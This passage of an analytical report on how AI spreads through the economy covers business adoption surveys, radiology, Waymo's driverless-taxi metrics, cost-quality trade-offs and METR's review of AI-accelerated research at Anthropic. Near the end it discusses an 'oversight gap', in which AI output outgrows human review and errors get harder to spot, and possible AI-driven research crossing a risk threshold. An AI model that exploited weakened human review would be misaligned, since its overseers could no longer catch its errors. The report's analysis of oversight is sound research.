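|---|---|---|
| Bought | 55.9% (September 2026) | US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month |
| Used by some staff | 24.6% (autumn 2026) | US employers that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Used by some staff | 35% (June 2026) | UK businesses with at least ten employees that use at least one AI technology |
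| Used by some staff | 20% (2025) | EU businesses with at least ten employees that use AI |
| Used intensively | 3.5% (June 2026) | UK businesses with at least ten employees that use AI extensively |

No official survey directly measures whether businesses have reorganised their work around AI, but several cover likely signs of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers to a longer set of questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, without replacing any. The response rate was only about 10%, so the percentages could be inaccurate if firms interested in AI were more likely to reply.

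Executives also report light use of AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

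A British government survey carried out between January and April 2026 had similar results. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that AI use doubled in a year to 32%, but only 14% of businesses considered AI highly or critically important to their operations. Half of adopters reported a modest gain in productivity, and 64% had seen no immediate effect on costs.

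Job losses seem to depend on how a firm uses AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Reductions were more common where firms used AI in more functions or invested more in it, but not where workers used it for more of their tasks. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that AI has large effects when a business reorganises.

### Frontier firms and typical firms

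AI companies can measure use more precisely than a survey can, though only among their own customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by the output tokens they generate per active user. It calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June.

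All these firms had bought AI and could use the same models, so purchase figures would not show the gap. Frontier firms also made more use of plugins, which connect AI to a firm's own data and software. Each week, 21% of their active users used plugins, compared with 9% at typical firms.

The 8.3-fold gap probably exaggerates the difference in work done. An agent generates far more tokens than a chatbot, so a firm that switches to agents can move up the ranking before it gets much more done. OpenAI also reselects the top 10% each month, so the firms in it may change. Even so, typical firms' use grew only about two- to threefold over the past year, depending on the industry, which suggests that many still use AI mainly as a chatbot.

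Revenue is a good guide to how much AI customers buy, but it gives more weight to heavy users, which makes it a poor guide to how many customers there are. Suppose 100 firms each pay an AI company $1,000 a month, and ten of them raise their spending to $8,300. The company's revenue rises by 73% without any new customers. Revenue also doesn't show whether customers profit from using AI. In a McKinsey survey that Benaich cites, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but only 37% credited it with any effect on operating profit.

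### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people have the technology at first, so few others see it or hear about it. Growth then speeds up as users show it to their colleagues and competitors, and slows again once most of the people who would ever want it have it. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

share = L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

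Here L is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, t is the date and m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The share grows at a rate of r × (1 − share ÷ L). When the share is tiny, the part in brackets is close to 1 whatever the ceiling is, so early growth can be used to estimate r but gives almost no information about L.

The table shows two technologies that both start at 1% and at first roughly double every year.

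| Year | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 11% | 14% |
| 6 | 21% | 38% |
| 8 | 27% | 67% |
| 10 | 29% | 83% |

They differ by less than a third of a percentage point after two years, which few surveys could detect, but after eight years one is more than twice as common as the other.

OpenAI reports that weekly users of Codex, its coding agent, have grown 108-fold since February in its business customers' legal departments, but only fivefold among engineers. The 108-fold increase could be from ten users to 1,080, or from 1,000 to 108,000. Growth among engineers is slower at least partly because so many of them were already using Codex.

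AI adoption by American firms may already be slowing. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Under the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks, an annual rate of about 49%. The lower rate could mean that adoption is starting to level off, but it could also result from the new question, which added a large group of users all at once.

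Firms' plans are a better guide to AI use over the next few months. According to TechInformed, businesses were too optimistic in 2023: they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their forecast in late 2025 was about right. In spring 2026 they expected about 22% of firms to be using AI by the autumn, and the share reached 24.6%. But a plan to start using AI within six months doesn't show how much of the work AI will eventually do.

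The logistic curve also assumes that adoption has a fixed ceiling. For AI, the ceiling can rise as models improve or laws change, and each stage of adoption has its own ceiling. For example, nearly every business might eventually use AI for something, while only a third reorganise around it.

### Do economic effects have to wait for people?

Narayanan and Kapoor cite these later stages to argue that AGI is not a milestone. In their view, AI affects the economy only once people have adopted it widely, which requires useful products, trained workers, reorganised companies, and suitable laws and norms. The pace of those changes depends on how fast people and institutions adapt, however quickly the models improve. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to have their full effect, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI.

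They also object to definitions such as OpenAI's, which require AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. Meeting the definition therefore depends partly on conditions outside the AI, so no laboratory test could show that an AI meets it. People also change jobs as AI takes over tasks, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" keeps changing.

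American factories illustrate the delay. Early buyers of electric motors often replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The biggest gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Around 1920, four decades after the first power stations opened, electricity drove only about half of factory machinery.

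But a sufficiently general AI might do much of its own integration, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* argues that a true AGI should in principle be able to talk to doctors and learn a hospital's peculiar systems, much as a new employee does, and hospitals already know how to take on new employees. Newman added that even a very intelligent AI might need some training on the job.

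Agents already do a little of this work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of what the company's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Some of these staff would previously have had to wait for a technical colleague to connect two systems or automate a report. But an agent can't give itself access to patient records or decide who pays when it makes a mistake.

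Evidence also suggests that, so far, AI needs more organisational change than other technologies. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that organisational capital, which includes good management practices, was more closely tied to British firms' use of AI than to their use of other technologies. Firms that were good at setting targets were more likely to adopt AI. Even if well-run firms adopt every technology sooner, that wouldn't explain why the link is stronger for AI.

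The other main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies such as personal computers. Until August 2025, the average OpenAI employee did less than 10% of their AI use, measured in tokens, through Codex. By June 2026 that share was more than 85%, and even the legal and recruiting departments had switched. A whole company can evidently change its tools in under a year when staff have free access to capable agents and face few obstacles.

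OpenAI is not a typical employer, however, and its staff were moving from one of its own products to another. The British figures are a fairer test, and they show rapid growth at the early stages of adoption but little at the later ones. Between late 2023 and June 2026, the share of businesses using AI nearly tripled, while the average number of AI technologies per user rose only from 1.4 to 1.6.

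Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that wide use doesn't guarantee large economic effects, but the case for *decades* of delay is weaker because it rests on earlier technologies, such as electricity, that couldn't help to install themselves. In June, the ONS asked for the first time how extensively businesses use AI, so its 3.5% figure is a useful baseline. If that figure grows as quickly as basic use has, the comparison with electricity will look weak.

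### Fax machines and network effects

Newman asked how quickly a business that still used fax instead of email in 2023 would switch from people to AI. In a footnote, he gives a better explanation than inertia for why such a business keeps using fax. If every firm in a market exchanges documents by fax, none can easily stop on its own. For example, a clinic that stopped using fax would lose its referrals from every other clinic that still used it.

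This is a network effect, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Network effects can delay a change for years and then make it sudden, because once most clinics have stopped faxing, the rest have few others to fax.

Many uses of AI don't require other people to change how they work. An accountant can use AI without asking clients to change anything, and an AI can read incoming faxes and answer by fax. In that respect AI is easier to adopt than email was. Customers' expectations are harder to get around. In Newman's other example, a firm may not dare to send a robot to visit customers if its competitors send human sales representatives. This obstacle could persist even if the robot were better at selling.

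### Why radiologists still have jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiology looked ideal for automation because the images were digital, hospitals had millions of past examples, and programs were quickly getting better at recognising pictures.

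The predicted collapse in jobs didn't happen. In 2025, American hospitals offered more than 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record. Radiologists' average pay was around $500,000, roughly 50% more than in 2015. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, because he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing.

By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most do one narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke or measuring a nodule, and most are authorised only to assist a doctor. A hospital that owns a dozen of them may therefore still need a radiologist to read every scan.

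Payment is another obstacle. American insurers pay for a radiologist's reading but usually nothing extra for the software, so a hospital has to recover the cost through faster or better work. At $500,000 for 2,000 hours a year, a radiologist's time costs about $4 a minute, so a program that saves one minute per scan is worth at most about $4 a scan, unless it also prevents errors. There are exceptions. In 2020, for example, Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 per patient for a program that detects strokes.

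The radiologist who signs a report is also liable for it, and so still has to look at the image even if the software is usually right. If a hospital removed the radiologist, someone else would have to accept that liability. The maker of an AI that screens for diabetic eye disease has accepted it, and the FDA has let that system make its diagnosis without a doctor since 2018. So regulators do allow independent AI in medicine when the task is narrow and the evidence is good.

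Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers who timed radiologists at Vancouver hospitals in the early 2010s found that they spent about 36% of their working time interpreting images. They also spoke to other doctors, supervised scans, performed procedures and taught. If AI made reading instant and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many patients. Demand for scans has been growing, so this increase wouldn't necessarily put anyone out of work.

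If the law allowed AI to read every scan alone, probably few radiologists would lose their jobs to the narrow devices now on the market, because the devices' quality also limits their use. A program that does well at one hospital may do worse at another with different scanners and patients. In 2018, researchers found that a pneumonia detector did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. Europe is a small test of how looser rules affect jobs. Since 2022 it has allowed one product to report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, yet European hospitals are still short of radiologists.

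If a perfect image reader appeared tomorrow, regulation would become the main constraint on automating that part of the job. American hospitals would still need the FDA's permission, a way to be paid and someone to accept liability. Regulation and quality are hard to separate completely because regulators base their limits partly on evidence of quality. A better program can therefore be approved for wider use, but only after its maker has run trials.

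Regulation doesn't seem to hold back medicine's other uses of AI. In Kent Applied's figures, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early autumn 2026, slightly more than the 24.6% of all businesses. Much of that use is presumably for paperwork, which doesn't need FDA clearance. Across the British economy, the ONS found that businesses cited regulation as a barrier less often than cost or a lack of expertise. In the British government's survey, 65% of businesses that hadn't adopted AI said they lacked a clear business case or proof that it would pay off. A more useful product would probably do more to increase adoption among those firms than a change in the law.

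## Self-driving cars measured on all six attributes

Driverless taxis have gone from demonstration to paid service, and California requires their operators to report figures that most AI companies can keep private. The best data is on Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

- **1995:** A car from Carnegie Mellon University steers itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States, while researchers work the accelerator and brakes.
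- **2005:** Five vehicles with nobody aboard finish a 132-mile desert race organised by the US military.
- **2009:** Google starts the project that becomes Waymo.
- **2018:** An Uber test car kills a pedestrian.
- **2020:** Waymo opens a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.
- **August 2023:** California fully approves driverless taxis in San Francisco for Waymo and its rival Cruise. Cruise stops in October, after one of its cars drags a pedestrian.
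- **March 2026:** Waymo reaches 500,000 paid rides a week.
- **November 2026:** California bars Waymo from its freeways.

| Attribute | Measure | Early value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cost per car or per mile | Not public | Not public (revenue is about $1.70 per mile) |
| Availability | Cars in the fleet | About 600 in the two main cities (September 2024) | 4,488 (November 2026) |
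| Quality | Crashes per mile, compared with people | 64% fewer (2017 study, test drivers aboard) | 68% fewer (2021 to 2024, nobody at the wheel) |
| Independence | Human help per 1,000 miles | 0.8 disengagements (2014–15) | 4.9 stops for remote assistance (summer 2026) |
| Speed | Average trip time | Not public | About 16 minutes (2025) |
| Adoption | Paid rides a week | 10,000 (May 2023) | Over 500,000 (November 2026) |

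The early and late figures in the table measure different things, so comparing them directly gives the false impressions that the cars need six times as much help as a decade ago and that they have hardly become safer.

### Help from people

A disengagement happens when the software gives up control or a test driver takes over. California required companies to report disengagements during testing, but let them judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. Google's first report listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. A company could improve its figure by testing on easy roads, or by deciding afterwards that a takeover hadn't been necessary. The reports also didn't cover paid service, because the California Department of Motor Vehicles didn't require them under deployment permits. The department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize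 Trucks and Transit* describes the reports that replace them, which cover events such as system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

When a car has no driver, the nearest equivalent to a driver taking over is remote assistance. A car that is unsure what to do asks a person in a distant office, who gives advice but doesn't steer. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in California between July and September, or about four per 100 rides. Such stops are much less serious than a driver grabbing the wheel. The count may leave out questions that staff answered before the car had to stop. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies the senator asked refused to say how often remote staff step in.

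Staffing gives another estimate. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Seventy people around the clock is 11,760 hours a week, which comes to under two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. A human driver would have spent about 16 minutes on the ride itself. (Neither figure includes the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.)

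That average doesn't show what happens when hundreds of cars need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm first. Waymo told regulators that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point that day. If 70 staff were on duty worldwide, as in February, there were about 12 of these cars per staff member. The city's transport agency (SFMTA) and other city departments reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire service's response.

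Remote staff can also make mistakes. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

### Crash comparisons

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same cities and years. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

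The result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. For most of the period, companies had to report any contact at all, while people leave about half their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read every report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 64 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

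So the case that Waymo is safer than people depends on a judgement about which crashes to ignore. That judgement looks fair, because Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against Waymo, and insurance claims, which don't depend on anyone calling the police, also suggest that Waymo is safer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

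The choice of roads matters almost as much. These are two estimates of injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco:

| | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, to 2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% fewer |
| Waymo's safety page, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |

The two human rates differ fivefold. Waymo raises its figure about 1.5-fold to account for injuries that people never report, and also adjusts it for how often its cars use each part of the city. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and make neither adjustment. Compared with their human rate, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would be a reduction of only 47%. Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on these streets, but the exact percentage doesn't deserve much weight.

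Both comparisons leave out freeways. In the IIHS comparison, no one died in Waymo's cars or in other cars involved in Waymo's crashes. But at the human rate, 50 million miles would produce only about 1.1 fatal crashes, so average drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had no one inside, which reduces injuries even if the driving is no better.

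### Money, cars, minutes and rides

Cost has the poorest data. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026, when its cars drove about four million miles a week. That is about $1.70 in revenue per mile. If Waymo was losing money, as seems likely during a fast expansion, its cost per mile was higher than that.

Cost per mile also differs from cost per *passenger* mile. Hubbard finds that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter carried no rider, up from 41.1% in the second. If every mile cost $2, that increase alone would raise the cost of carrying someone a mile from $3.40 to $3.84.

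The fleet figure of 4,488 comes from safety recalls, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. A recall can include cars sitting in a depot or testing in a city with no service yet. The total also doesn't show how unevenly Waymo spreads its cars across cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and only dozens in Denver.

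The 16-minute average trip time is 3.8 million rider hours divided by 14 million trips, both from Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025). It apparently excludes the wait for the car, and there is no comparable figure for human drivers on the same routes. Losing the use of freeways must have slowed some journeys, since 15 miles takes 15 minutes at 60 mph and 36 minutes at 25 mph.

Paid rides have the clearest trend. Waymo went from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* estimated that the same growth would probably bring a million by early 2026, but the actual number was about half that. Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* gives 50,000 for May 2024, so rides grew fivefold in each of the first two years or so and then only doubled in the next. In November 2026 Waymo still reported "over half a million".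 The true figure may be higher, since its rides in California that September were up 50% on a year earlier.

The number of cities Waymo serves is uncertain. In the same week of November, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 operating areas, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted 15. Either way, Waymo's cars drive six million miles a week, only about one in every 10,000 miles that Americans drive.

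### Which thresholds came first, and what held up the rest

| Threshold | First met | Wait since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Steers itself for about 98% of a long drive | 1995 | |
| Carries the public with nobody at the wheel, in one area | 2020 | 25 years |
| Has full approval in San Francisco | August 2023 | About 3 years |
| Has driven enough to show that it crashes less than people | Around 2024 | Up to a year |
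| Gives 500,000 paid rides a week | March 2026 | About 2 years |
| Drives on freeways without repeated safety halts | Not yet | |
| Costs less per mile than a taxi with a driver | Unknown | |

Waymo's cars may have been safer than people well before 2024, but nobody could have shown it until the cars were deployed more widely. They drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, over which an average person would have had 0.3 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Kusano and colleagues, using 7.1 million miles of data in 2024, found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers.

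Waiting for permits explains little of the 11 years between the start of Google's project and the Phoenix launch, because Arizona required very few. Permits took longer in California. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), from the state's taxi regulator, dates its pilot programme to 2018, its first driverless passenger permit to June 2021 and its first permit for a full driverless service to June 2022. Permits could therefore account for much of the three years between the Phoenix and San Francisco launches, though San Francisco is also a harder place to drive.

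Hardware cost probably didn't delay the launch much either. Google could afford expensive test cars, and Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut the price of its main laser sensor by about 90%, from $75,000. Cost may well be limiting the size of the fleet now, but this can't be confirmed without Waymo's accounts.

Public reaction to crashes has hurt individual companies. Teoh and colleagues say the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down both programmes. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record. Waymo kept going, and Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that passenger travel stayed below half a million miles a month until mid-2024, then reached nearly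 five million by September 2025. If Cruise's crash held Waymo back, it did so only for months.

That leaves rare situations, which probably account for most of the long wait before Phoenix and still cause trouble. In May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo halted freeway trips for more than two months, made changes and resumed. Then in November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), and the state imposed its ban. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide within a week. The permit delay was the regulator's response to a driving fault that the first round of fixes hadn't cured.

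### From 99% to 100%

In *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, Newman used self-driving cars to argue that going from 99% of a job to 100% can take many years. For driving, "99%" badly understates how much improvement is left. A car that crashed in 1% of its miles would crash 10,000 times per million miles, about 2,500 times as often as people do. Even if its crash rate fell a thousandfold, it would still crash more than twice as often as a human driver.

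The percentage also depends on whether it is measured per mile or per ride. Waymo's cars stop for remote help about once every 206 miles, so they drive roughly 99.5% of miles without it, but complete only about 96% of rides without it.

Newman's claim holds for self-driving cars. About 25 years passed between the 98% drive and the first public driverless service, but researchers in the 1990s had far less money and much weaker computers, so the 11 years from 2009 are a better measure of the difficulty. Self-driving cars still haven't reached 100%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that no vehicle can yet drive itself under all conditions.

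But Waymo didn't need a 100% solution to open for business, because it chose where to operate and built cars that stop and request advice when they're stuck. Newman allowed that a 99% solution can be useful "if it fails gracefully". A single car waiting at a kerb for advice meets that condition, but hundreds of cars waiting during a blackout may not.

### How far the comparison carries over to office work

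Much office work lacks the features that slowed the automation of driving. Waymo has to buy and equip every extra car and get permission in each new place, whereas a developer can offer a new model to customers in most countries on the day it's ready. Mistakes in office work are also easier to fix, since a lawyer can correct a bad draft before sending it, while a collision can't be undone. The standard is often lower too. If a clerk makes a mistake on 2% of forms, software that gets 99% right is better, while a car that was 99% reliable would be thousands of times too dangerous.

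In other ways, driving was an easier problem than office work. It's one job, failures are fairly obvious, and engineers can practise it over millions of similar miles. An office has hundreds of different tasks, and an error in a forecast or a contract might go unnoticed for a year.

Some office tasks are also more like driving than drafting. An agent that can transfer money or delete a database may do damage before anyone can check its work, so its owner needs reliability much closer to Waymo's crash rate than to the clerk's 98%.

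## How the six attributes trade off and affect one another

The owner of an agent that transfers money can make it more reliable by having a second model check every transfer. The checks cost money and take time, so quality improves while cost and speed get worse. Buyers face trade-offs like this with the models already on sale. Over months and years, the attributes also affect one another. For instance, cheaper AI attracts more customers, whose payments pay for more chips.

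### Buying quality with computing power

The simplest way to get better work from a trained model is to let it reason for longer, but each improvement costs more than the last. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by roughly equal steps each time the computing power per question was multiplied by the same factor. If going from $1 to $10 a question adds ten points, the next ten points cost another $90 a question, and the ten after that another $900.

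A buyer can also pay for many attempts and keep the best. Longer reasoning delays the answer unless the buyer also pays for faster serving, but separate attempts can run at the same time. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − 0.7^k.

The system then needs a way to pick out the right answer. For code, it could run a set of automatic tests. Without a test, it can choose the most common answer, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

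| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that passes 10% of wrong answers | Perfect checker, but half the tasks are beyond the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 68% | 49% |
| 8 | 94% | 79% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 81% | 50% |

With the imperfect checker, each attempt has a 30% chance of being right and a 7% chance of being wrong but passing. So 81% of the answers that pass are right (30 of every 37), however many attempts the buyer pays for. In the last column, the AI succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others, so extra attempts soon solve almost no more tasks.

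The best-known example is a preview of OpenAI's o3, tested in December 2024 on the first ARC-AGI test, which consists of puzzles about patterns of coloured squares. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that François Chollet, who created the test, put the cost at about $30 a task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported a score of 75.7% in the efficient mode, with six attempts per task, and 87.5% in the other, with 1,024. Spending a hundred times as much therefore roughly halved the failure rate, at a cost of about $25,000 for each additional task solved.

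A year later, ARC Prize found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task, a slightly better result for about 1/260 of the price Chollet had given. The price fell much faster than Newman's 3.2-fold a year, although one puzzle test is weak evidence about the price of work in general. The price of that score may have fallen further in the year since. AI first achieved a strong ARC-AGI score in 2024, but a company that could afford only $12 a puzzle had to wait until 2025 for one.

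### The cost-quality frontier

When Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, it compared Ergo with Claude Opus 5.5 on its own coding test. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

The cost-quality frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats on both cost and quality. If Ergo and Opus 5.5 were the only models on sale, both would be on it, because neither beats the other on both counts. A model that passed 60% of the tasks at a fifth of Opus's cost would not be on it, because Ergo would be cheaper and better. The 2024 version of o3 dropped off the ARC-AGI frontier for the same reason.

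A model that costs less per attempt can cost more per accepted result. In the earlier software example, an attempt cost $7.20 and an engineer's check cost $30. If those were the costs of using Opus 5.5, an accepted result would cost ($7.20 + $30) / 0.85 = $43.76. With Ergo it would cost ($0.72 + $30) / 0.65 = $47.26, because the engineer would have to check more failures. If automatic tests could do the checking at no cost, Ergo would be much cheaper, at $1.11 per accepted result compared with $8.47 for Opus 5.5.

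Companies can also combine models. With free, reliable tests, a company could try Ergo on every task and give Opus only the 35% that Ergo failed. This would solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone, for about 45% of the cost. (The saving would be smaller if Opus took longer than usual on those tasks, which seems likely.)

### "AI can do it" needs a budget, a time limit and an amount of help

Suppose an agent takes an hour and $10 to attempt a certain kind of bug fix, and succeeds 40% of the time. Free tests show which attempts worked. Fifteen minutes of advice from an engineer costs $30 and raises the success rate to 95%.

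| Total budget | Time limit | Engineer's help | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 30 minutes | None | 0% |
| $10 | 1 hour | None | 40% |
| $40 | 1 hour | None | 87% |
| $40 | 75 minutes | 15 minutes | 95% |

The 87% comes from running four copies at once. With four hours to spare, the company could run the attempts one after another and stop at the first success, which would give the same 87% for about $22 on average.

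The claim "AI can fix this kind of bug" could be fair for the last row but false for the first, even though the agent is the same in both. A curve of success against spending would therefore be more useful than a single score. Tom Cunningham surveyed measures of this kind for METR in July 2026.

### Cheaper AI can cause a shortage

Suppose developers make a model more efficient, so each chip generates ten times as many tokens and the price per token falls by 90%. If customers respond by using five times as many tokens, half the chips become available for other work. If they use 30 times as many, the number of chips needed triples. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

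Demand for AI currently seems to be growing faster than the supply of computing power. Cost and availability can then move in opposite directions, so that a copy of an AI system takes fewer chips to run but is harder for customers to get.

Shortages also encourage investment, because customers' payments help pay for more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold at the time of the calculation in 2026.

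Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. This explains much of the acceleration. Suppose one company's revenue starts at $80 million and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another's starts at $20 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate is constant.

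Even record revenue can't do much to shorten the years it takes to build a new chip factory.

### Better work can mean more checking

An agent that makes fewer mistakes should need less checking per result. But if its error rate halves while its output grows eightfold, people have eight times as much to review and four times as many errors to find.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow the gap by helping with reviews, and agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. AI could also widen the gap, because errors may become harder to notice and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot them.

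Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from single digits before February 2025, according to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic warned that people will become the bottleneck if they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI that speeds up AI research could improve several attributes at once. A more efficient algorithm lowers costs and lets the same chips run more copies of a model, while better training can improve quality and independence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work but can't yet design and build its own successor without people.

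Anthropic later let METR investigate the size of the effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

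METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that estimate, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, so Lewis's warning about the index's units applies. Messier work may not have sped up as much.

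METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottlenecks holding Anthropic back.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. There is reasonable public evidence for the faster pace on benchmarks but very little for the 80% guess.

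METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

### What a doubling would mean for researchers

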